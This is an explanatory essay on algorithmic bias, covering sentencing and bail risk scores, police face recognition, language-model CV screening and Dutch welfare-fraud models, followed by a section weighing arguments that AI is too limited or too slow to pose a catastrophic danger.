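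Virginia gave judges a risk score to use in sentencing. They responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. Yet *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper gives part of the explanation. Young people got high scores because they are more likely to reoffend, but judges regularly showed them leniency anyway. If judges had strictly followed the recommendations, fewer people would have gone to prison, but young people would have received longer sentences.

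Judges elsewhere paid the tools even less attention. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, rejected as many as 66% of recommendations to release people. For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a researcher interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing score. Critics had warned that the score would worsen racial bias, and supporters had hoped it would steer more people towards alternatives to prison. Most judges ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time".

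A large simulated gain can disappear in several ways. Judges may follow a score only when they already agree with it. If a tool would change 20 decisions in every 100 and judges accept a quarter of those changes, only five decisions change. Those five may also be the wrong ones, because judges have more reason to accept a high risk score than a low one. If someone they release commits a murder, the newspapers will report it, but nobody hears about a harmless person who stayed in jail. Judges also care about things the score leaves out, such as how much blame a 19-year-old deserves. The tools in most courts are simple checklists, far cruder than the New York model.

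The way a court presents a score matters too. Albright studied a period in Kentucky when the risk predictions that judges saw stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed, and the judges' decisions changed as well. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations*, likewise argue that the way courts introduced these tools has limited what they could achieve. Judges can also reintroduce the old disparities. The computer scientist Deborah Raji, in a thread summarised in Data Smart Schools' *Deb Raji on what 'algorithmic bias' is*, pointed to evidence that Kentucky judges overruled lenient recommendations more often when the defendant was Black.

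The bail study supports the claim that an algorithm can predict better than judges, and it shows how much a city could gain from using one well. It doesn't show that courts with scores are fairer than courts without them. When courts in Kentucky and Virginia started using scores, the benefits were small or absent.

### Scale, secrecy and appeal

Even an algorithm that is less biased than the average person can do damage in ways a person can't, because many employers can use it and all reject the same people. In her 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil describes a student with bipolar disorder who applied for summer jobs in several shops. They all used the same personality test, and they all turned him down. If ten managers decide independently, and each has an even chance of rejecting an applicant, the chance that all ten reject him is about one in a thousand.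 If all ten use one program with the same rejection rate, the chance is one in two.

Scale also makes bias easier to fix. The makers of the hospital algorithm improved the scores of millions of patients by changing one target, while retraining every doctor would take much longer. Arkoudas adds that researchers can run a program as often as they like, changing one input at a time, which makes even an opaque algorithm easier to examine than a judge's mind. This requires access to the program, which the public usually lacks, and companies often treat the details as trade secrets.

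People also need some way to challenge a mistake. When Arkansas began using an algorithm to set hours of home care, Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who needed help getting out of bed, lost 20 hours a week and could not find out why. Only a lawsuit revealed errors in the program, including in how it handled cerebral palsy. Moschella partly agrees. He thinks people may need a right to challenge decisions on loans or school places that is at least as good as the one they had before AI. A fair comparison of algorithms with human decision-makers would therefore count lost explanations and appeals as well as any reduction in bias.

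### Face recognition after the first audit

Face recognition is the best example for the claim that developers can correct bias. Moschella writes that its weaknesses "can and have been corrected through better data", and cites an earlier ITIF paper for the claim that the best algorithms are neither racist nor sexist.

The first well-known audit was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female. For lighter-skinned men, no product had an error rate above 0.8%. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM. Classifying gender is a different task from identifying someone, which is what police use facial recognition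 to do.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a few months after the results came out. On darker-skinned women, Microsoft's error rate had dropped to 1.5%, Face++'s to 4.1% and IBM's to 17%. They also tested two companies that the first audit had left out, and found that Amazon misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5%. The firms named in the first audit had improved quickly, but these competitors, which sold the same kind of product, had not fixed the problem. ITIF is right that companies can fix such problems and have an incentive to, but here the incentive came largely from critics.

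In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many of the algorithms wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. But the gaps varied widely, and some of the most accurate algorithms showed little or no difference when searching a database. ITIF's paper relied on the results for those algorithms. NIST still tests new versions as companies submit them. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, NIST's results show improvement in later versions of a program that British police use.

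But the police were not using the later versions. They search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, with a program that the German company Cognitec released in 2020.

### The setting the police chose

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested that program for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, most of them actors and extras, and a database of about 180,000 custody images divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches, and the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them.

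The program was much less reliable when the person being searched for was not in the database. It gives every possible match a similarity score, and an operator can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. The table shows the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database, then the share that returned a wrong person when the right one was missing.

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
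|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

One program can therefore look unbiased or severely biased depending on a number that the operator picks. It made no false matches at 0.90, but at 0.80 it made them for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. Results at the stricter setting were still unequal, because the program found only 83% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 99% of the Asian men. A missed match may leave a crime unsolved, though it doesn't put an innocent person under suspicion.

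A false match puts the people whose photographs are in the database at risk, since one of them may become a suspect. Most false candidates are of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search photograph, so each group's risk also depends on whom the police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory adjusted the searches to resemble actual arrests, Black women made up 9% and white men 29%. The program's bias had not changed, but the adjusted searches included many more white men.

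Police chiefs knew about the bias long before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and raised the threshold to reduce it. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. Even the data protection regulator did not hear of the bias until late 2025, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

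That drop was far steeper than the laboratory results would suggest, since even the strictest setting in the laboratory found nine in ten of the people it could have found. Some of the lost matches must have been false. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, while police often search with blurred security-camera images, and a strict threshold is likely to reject many correct matches for those images.

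The government and the police have refused to say which threshold they use now. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that, at the police setting, the program succeeds over 99% of the time when the right person is in the database. Based on the laboratory's figures, that success rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The *Summary* says these differences arise "in a limited set of circumstances".

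### Wrongful arrests

A false match does no harm if an officer rejects it. Under British guidance, a match is only a lead, and a trained operator and an investigator must both check it. But police inspectors found that some investigators did not know this and that others acted on matches without looking for enough supporting evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

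The same failure has occurred in American cases. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for passing a bad cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge allowed his lawsuit against the detective to proceed, ruling that an AI match alone cannot justify an arrest. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) reports that officers in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches as enough for an arrest.

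A more accurate program would prevent some of these arrests, but it would not remove the danger of misidentification. If the culprit is not in the database and the program has no minimum score for a match, it still returns the person who looks most like him. A larger database is likely to contain a closer lookalike, whom an officer or a witness can more easily mistake for the culprit. Detroit police showed Robert Williams's photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video.

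CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. In Britain, police documents from late 2025 record no wrongful arrests from more than half a million searches of the national database between 2018 and 2024. Critics who call the problem rare can fairly cite these small numbers, but they are minimum figures. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch told the Guardian that police don't log their use of the technology, so a person may become a suspect without learning why.

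An error rate can look tiny or troubling depending on which total is used. In a trial in Western Australia, cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces in real time, and police reported 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one incorrect alert for every 153,000 faces, or one for every 14 arrests. The first figure matters to someone deciding whether to walk past the camera, while the second is closer to what an officer needs to know after receiving an alert.

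These figures would not satisfy some opponents of police face recognition. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. This is an objection to surveillance, so a perfectly accurate algorithm would strengthen it.

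### Language models that rank job applicants

Arkoudas knew of no documented case of an algorithm discriminating in the workplace. He points out that Amazon's recruiting tool was an experiment that the company's recruiters never used, and that its results were almost random. But in 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company denied wrongdoing. If the claim was right, somebody wrote the rule on purpose, so the case is little evidence about bias that a system picks up from data.

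Language models raise that second problem, because an employer can now ask one to read hundreds of CVs. Researchers test them by sending the same CV under different names and seeing whether the result changes. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan did this in 2024 with more than 500 real CVs, a similar number of job descriptions and 120 names. They used three models that turn a text into a list of numbers, which can be compared to measure how closely a CV resembles a job description. They found a statistically significant preference for white-sounding names in 85.1% of their tests, and for women's names in only 11.1%. This does not mean that a white applicant had an 85% chance of beating a Black one.

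Studies from 2025 found preferences in the other direction. David Rozado gave 22 chatbot models pairs of equally qualified candidates for 70 occupations, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. Across 30,800 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time, so order had a bigger effect than gender. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that several leading models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12%.

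A third study from 2025 found both patterns. Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 made-up CVs, one at a time. Women got higher scores than men with the same qualifications, while Black men got lower scores than white men. The differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points.

The results conflict partly because the studies gave different systems different tasks. Wilson and Caliskan measured how similar two texts are, using models that had not been trained to avoid discrimination. Developers do train chatbots to avoid it, and that training may overcorrect. The wording of the request also has a large effect. Karvonen and Marks found little bias when they gave the model simple instructions not to discriminate. When they added details that a real employer would include, such as a company description and a demand to interview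 only the top 10% of applicants, bias appeared despite the instructions.

Forcing a choice between two CVs can also exaggerate a preference. If the CVs are identical except for the name, even a very weak preference for one name decides the result every time. Real applicants differ in experience and skill, so a weak preference would usually matter only when two of them were nearly equal. Scoring each CV separately gives a better measure of how much the name matters, although the effect on hiring then depends on the score the employer requires.

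The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to some of the largest companies in the United States. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. That gap is about the size of the differences that An and colleagues found, so these studies give no clear reason to think that language models are much less or much more biased than recruiters.

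Keeping a person in charge does not necessarily help. In a 2025 experiment, Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates with advice from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice, but when the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its advice up to 90% of the time. Nobody can predict a system's effect from the software alone, because people may defer to it, as these participants did, or ignore it, as Pennsylvania's judges did.

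### Checking a claim that software is fairer, or fixed

A claim that an algorithm beats people, or no longer has a bias, is worth little without some details:

- Which version did the researchers test, and is it the one in use? The Home Office has bought a replacement for the Cognitec program, and a companion *Summary* (2025) says it can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. It was due to begin work in 2026, yet in November the inspectors still found a program more likely to flag people from ethnic minorities wrongly. With language models the versions change even faster, and companies have since replaced most of the chatbots in the 2025 hiring studies.
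- At which threshold, and on how many people? "No significant difference" can mean that the test was too small to find one. At 0.85 the Cognitec program returned a wrong person in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for white women, but the laboratory judged the differences at that setting too small to count as statistically significant. It had photographs of only 60 Black women.
- Which people is the software being compared with, and will it replace them or advise them? The New York study compared an algorithm with judges deciding alone. A court that plans to give judges a score needs to know how judges decide after seeing it, and how a cheaper reform, such as clearer rules on release, would have done instead.
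- Has anybody measured results in use? A laboratory can find out whether a program confuses two faces, but not whether a detective will check the match. Before the regulator audited it, Essex Police stopped using live face recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). A force can find such problems only if it keeps records of its searches and of what happened to the people it stopped.

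## Looking for harms that a bias audit does not show

Most bias audits compare groups with one another, so a tool that treats everyone equally badly can pass. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, co-wrote a standard textbook on measuring fairness and calls that work "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), he argues that the movement for fair algorithms has prevented few harms, because an algorithm's statistics are a poor guide to what happens to people.

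Narayanan thinks the problem is misdescribed. In his view, algorithms do serious harm, and much of it escapes notice because researchers look mainly for gaps between groups. He asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's error rates. Courts would still be jailing people for what they might do, using scores that defendants can hardly understand or challenge.

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that an algorithm can meet mathematical standards of fairness and still make oppression worse. Tech Policy Press' *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* gives the example of software that flags poor families for fraud investigation at the same rate across racial groups, but equal rates do not justify watching poor people so closely.

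### Why fairness became the main question

The movement is a little over ten years old. Narayanan thinks each group that joined it had its own reason to make fairness the main question:

- Computer scientists and statisticians could ignore the organisation using the algorithm and work on a clean mathematical problem.
- Legal scholars gained new puzzles under established law, such as how the rules on job discrimination apply to software.
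- Journalists had a story that readers grasped at once. Academics argued for years about whether COMPAS's unequal error rates mattered, but the public needed no persuading. A missing right of appeal rarely causes such outrage.
- Civil rights groups could draw attention to old injustices, partly because bias is easier to measure in one central program than in thousands of scattered human decisions.
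- Reformers could present redistribution as a technical correction, or as enforcement of existing law, and hope to avoid a political fight.

Narayanan calls the hope of avoiding politics a mirage. Somebody has to decide how strongly to correct an algorithm, which often means deciding how much one group should give up for another. His co-author Solon Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness corrections might be affirmative action in disguise, and that people would resist them once they saw them that way.

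Companies found fairness less threatening than demands to change how they hire or lend. In Narayanan's account, they adopted the criticism instead of fighting it, renamed it "AI ethics" or "responsible AI", and reduced it to vague principles that a few technical changes could satisfy. He admits that he is generalizing, but the market for hiring software gives his account some support.

### Hiring software that passes its audit

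A bias audit can leave untested a tool's validity, which is whether it predicts what it is sold as predicting. Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from screening candidates with AI unless the tool has had a bias audit, which compares how often the tool favours people from different groups. A program that picked candidates at random would do well in such an audit, but it would give the employer no information about who can do the work. If 600 men and 400 women applied for a job and the program picked one in ten, it would choose about 60 men and 40 women, and unsuitable men and women would be equally likely to get through.

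Narayanan has called some hiring products "elaborate random number generators". Some of these products assess personality from recorded answers to set questions, and others use games, such as one that measures how long an applicant waits before popping a virtual balloon. He knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance.

Reporters at Bavarian Broadcasting, a German public broadcaster, tested software from Retorio, a Munich company that assesses personality from video. Narayanan reports that the same video got a much higher score after the reporters digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* also describes how glasses affected the personality assessment.

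Retorio says its software measures how people come across, not how they see themselves. This is a partial answer, since a bookshelf may well make someone come across as more diligent. But Retorio also blames unfair hiring on recruiters' gut feelings, and software that copies observers' impressions is likely to copy those feelings too.

The journalist Hilke Schellmann and her colleagues found a cruder failure, according to an extract on downes.ca. Their test candidate read a Wikipedia entry aloud in German instead of answering the questions. A hiring tool called Curious Thing gave her 6 out of 9 for English both times she tried this. Another, MyInterview, rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the test applicants. These trials show that a hiring tool's score can mean very little, though there are too few of them to show how often such tools fail.

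Vendors advertise their bias audits to employers, who want reassurance and a defence against lawsuits. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews, said in a press release that it "leads the industry" in the ethical use of AI. Narayanan thinks such companies have won good publicity from audits while avoiding scrutiny of whether their products work. A buyer told that a tool has passed an audit should therefore ask what the auditor tested.

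Narayanan thinks a hiring tool does harm even if it is no better than a lottery, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess which tricks will work. Employers use these tools mostly for jobs such as shop and call-centre work, and seldom for the engineers and psychologists who build them. The burden falls on lower-paid people, which an audit of one product cannot reveal because it covers only the people who take that test. Narayanan concedes that ordinary interviews are poor predictors too, so the software may choose no worse than the recruiter did.

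### Why the harms persist

Narayanan knows of dozens of publicised injustices involving algorithms, but few that anyone corrected by treating them as discrimination. He attributes the rest to three causes.

A statistical gap may be a symptom of a broken institution. Many companies do not know how to identify good workers, and buying software lets them avoid admitting it. Correcting the software's bias is then "a bandage for a bandage". The remedy would be to reform hiring itself, though he admits that movements to reform particular institutions, such as the criminal courts, have had mixed results.

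A second cause is the lack of explanations and appeals. Providing them takes staff, and organisations often buy software to save on staff. According to Narayanan, vendors repeatedly promise full automation and then, when mistakes appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

The third is political disagreement. In 2016 Amazon was choosing neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based, it said, on cost and efficiency. Reporters found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a qualifying area. Narayanan thinks this is unjust because it prolongs old inequalities. But people disagree about how large a gap is acceptable and how much past injustice a company has to repair. Researchers can define fairness to support almost any answer, so he thinks these questions should be settled through democratic politics. He adds that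 fairness researchers have neglected the slow work of changing public opinion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Narayanan's example of missing appeals comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners to as much as 96% for the poorest. It pays in advance and works out the correct sum later. From 2011 it became increasingly harsh on fraud, and in 2013 the tax authority began using a model that scored applications for the risk of errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) pieces together from official documents how the model worked. It gave higher risk scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens.

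When the model selected a family, the tax authority suspended payments to the family, and an official reviewed the case but could not see what had produced the score. The authority asked parents for more evidence but refused to tell them what was missing. It could reclaim everything because of a forgotten signature or a late payment of the parent's own share.

If a family's childcare cost €20,000 a year and the government covered 96% of it, a parent who fell behind on the remaining €800 could have to repay €19,200. A high earner would owe about €6,700 for the same lapse. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and the debt was over €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence and refused to let the parent repay in instalments. It also had to seize enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue innocent people.

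Families lost their homes or broke up under the strain. The scandal became public in 2018, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The number of victims is still in dispute. The government has compensated 44,000 people, but NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that a newspaper investigation found at least 20,000 of them were not victims. Officials had assumed that these parents received no letter warning them that payments would stop, although records showed that many had received one. The finance ministry replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file.

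A bias audit should have caught the model's use of citizenship, which Amnesty International calls racial profiling. Removing it would have changed which parents officials investigated, but not what happened to them afterwards. Amnesty describes the model as a "small but important" part of the scandal. The case supports Narayanan's view that a lack of explanations and appeals can do great damage, though any account that left out discrimination would be incomplete.

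### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Caseworkers were already doing this, and more than half of the investigations they prompted found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, saving €2.4 million a year.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained Amsterdam's welfare fraud model and its test results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the experiment, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the measurements.

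The city took unusual care in designing the model. It chose a type that let staff trace its predictions to particular facts, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The designers also tried to avoid details like postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte were among those who approved the project.

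The city also had to choose a definition of fairness. It decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group, counting everybody in the group, unlike the false positive rate. These are the results for the first model:

| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
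| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing wrong (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Yet its flags were less reliable for Dutch citizens. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch citizens more often.

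To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to everyone else, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. The retrained model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the gap between parents and other applicants widened, as did the difference in how reliable the flags were for Dutch and non-Dutch people.

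In mid-2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. Investigations went up, and the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding problems. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than non-Dutch citizens.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the extra investigations arose because the model greatly overestimated risk. More than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 88 of 800 men and 107 of 800 women, or 22% more women than men. Even if it treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that wide would appear about one time in seven.

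The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city had spent roughly €535,000. It went back to relying on caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected. The model's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, marks it as out of use. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists as advantages that the model treats groups more equally than the old process and assesses applications better than staff.

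The bias tests exposed one fault before the pilot and others during it, early enough for the city to stop. But they could not resolve the objection of the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates that had asked the city to drop the project in March 2022. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was "disproportionate". Members worried more about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and about officials who distrusted them. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

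### Studying the whole organisation

Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the organisation that makes the decisions, its rules and staff, and the people it judges, as well as the software. His use of "bureaucracy" includes private companies and does not imply red tape.

Part of this work would look at how organisations set their goals. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials rarely agree on their values in advance, and discover them by choosing between actual policies. Machine learning needs a stated goal from the start, so engineers may end up choosing it, and they may pick whatever is easiest to program. Narayanan says algorithms for allocating donated organs came to be based on maximising total benefit rather than on other ideas of who deserves a transplant, with little public debate.

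Narayanan also wants researchers to weigh harms they usually ignore. Megan Stevenson, who studied Kentucky's bail reform, and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short jail stay is so harmful that no existing scoring tool can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify it. If so, the scores would not be a good reason to jail people even if they were equally accurate for every race. But survey answers about imagined crimes are shaky evidence, and Narayanan accepts that other methods might give different results.

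A third line of research concerns the people who apply the rules. In one study, a tenth of judges did better than an algorithm when they overruled it, apparently because they used information it lacked. Narayanan would like to know how these judges did it. He also imagines software that could explain its decisions, handle simple appeals and pass unfamiliar cases to a person, but in August 2025 he thought this was still some way off.

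His plan is much harder to carry out than a bias audit. He judges the fairness movement by its record, but his alternative has no record yet.

### What audits and lawsuits have achieved

Narayanan credits the movement with some repairs. Facebook changed how it delivers advertisements, Amazon dropped its biased recruiting tool, and British police altered a risk score that might have flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, lawsuits or the threat of them.

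Comparing outcomes by group can also reveal a wider fault. Researchers looking for a racial gap found that the hospital algorithm lacked validity because it predicted cost instead of illness. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, October 2026) describes an internal analysis at the UWV, a Dutch benefits agency, whose fraud unit had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The gap does not prove discrimination, but it led the social affairs minister to call for an investigation.

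Discrimination law gives applicants grounds to sue that they usually lack when a hiring test is merely useless or demeaning. Since a 1971 Supreme Court ruling, US employers have had to show that a test is related to the job if it screens out one racial group much more than another. Evidence of bias can therefore force an employer to prove that the test is valid, which Narayanan says vendors avoid doing. It can also lead to payment, as it did for the older applicants whom iTutorGroup's software allegedly rejected.

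Courts can be slow, though. According to parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a court in The Hague held the Dutch state liable on 25 November 2026 for harm to the children of a parent caught up in the childcare benefits scandal. The ruling came almost six years after the cabinet resigned.

Some Dutch bodies now want to stop such systems before they do harm. In 2021 Amnesty International asked for a ban on using nationality in risk scores. By June 2026 it wanted governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms altogether, according to van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026). Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026) reports that a state commission set up after the scandal gave similar advice that month. The commission reasoned that sorting citizens by postcode, education or income can easily lead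 to prohibited discrimination. It reached this sweeping proposal by asking the question that Narayanan considers too narrow.

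## Testing claims that AI is too limited or too slow to be a great danger

People dismiss the fear of an AI catastrophe on two different grounds. Some argue that AI systems lack the abilities needed to cause one, and that nobody knows how to build systems that have them. Others argue that very capable AI may well arrive, but will spread through society slowly enough for people to adapt and stay in charge. A scientific breakthrough by an AI system is evidence against the first argument but has little bearing on the second, which depends on how companies and governments respond and how laws change.

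### The comparison with a cat

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known advocate of the first argument. In 2024, while working at Meta, he called worries about AI threatening humanity "complete B.S.", according to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. Earlier that year, he wrote that before working out how to control machines far cleverer than people, researchers needed at least some first idea of how to build one that could outthink a house cat. He argues that cats have a mental model of the world, a lasting memory and some ability to reason and plan, and that language models only seem clever because people associate fluent speech with intelligence. According to TechSpot, he does not rule out human-level AI but thinks better language models will not lead to it.

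LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, and his view has hardly changed. In March 2026 he said that even the most sophisticated language models could not match a cat and would never lead to superintelligence, according to ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). He explained why in a talk the following month (Brown University, 2026). A system with a model of the world can predict the results of its actions, so it can compare several before choosing one. LeCun thinks that learning such a model takes images, video and other messy data, not just large amounts of text. In May he criticised a different warning, calling company heads' talk of mass job losses "extremely destructive", according to Angelo's *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (2026).

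El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, tried to test the whole argument for catastrophe against the record. Writing on 30 November 2025, he found no sustained self-improvement, no "autonomous strategic awareness" and no deadly misalignment that resisted correction. He also made more specific claims:

- Experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off.
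- No leading model had proposed, tested or deployed a new kind of architecture that people had not given it.
- Progress followed smooth curves, without any sudden acceleration.
- Research was yielding less for the money. Yearly spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

The last two claims were weak even then. Nobody can score more than 100% on an exam, so yearly gains have to shrink as models approach full marks. El Louadi's smooth curve shows expected rather than measured performance, which he calculated from the growth in computing power with a standard formula, so it could not have shown an acceleration that came from better methods. He also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. But for nearly all of that time no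 machine could do AI research, so those years provide little evidence about machines that can.

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar case after the dispute of September 2026, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, that several key inventions are missing, and that making language models larger will not supply them. AI companies expect their models to find these inventions. Newport regards this expectation as a speculation from the 1960s that lets people avoid discussing the technical details.

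### What AI systems did in 2026

On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. They wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Claude then helped cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*. The model had no existing proof to copy, so it is hard to argue that language models cannot reason or plan. But mathematics suits them unusually well, because the computer checks each step immediately and a failed attempt does little harm. The proof is not evidence that Claude understands the physical world as a cat does.

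Mazeika and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Remote Labor Index*, giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, and two other leading models about 21%. Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects, and the index covers only work that people can do remotely.

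Newport's objection depends on whether AI can help invent better AI. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research problems. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. Compared with the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 experts, it used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Choosing experiments well is part of research judgement, although the researchers had chosen the problems for the model.

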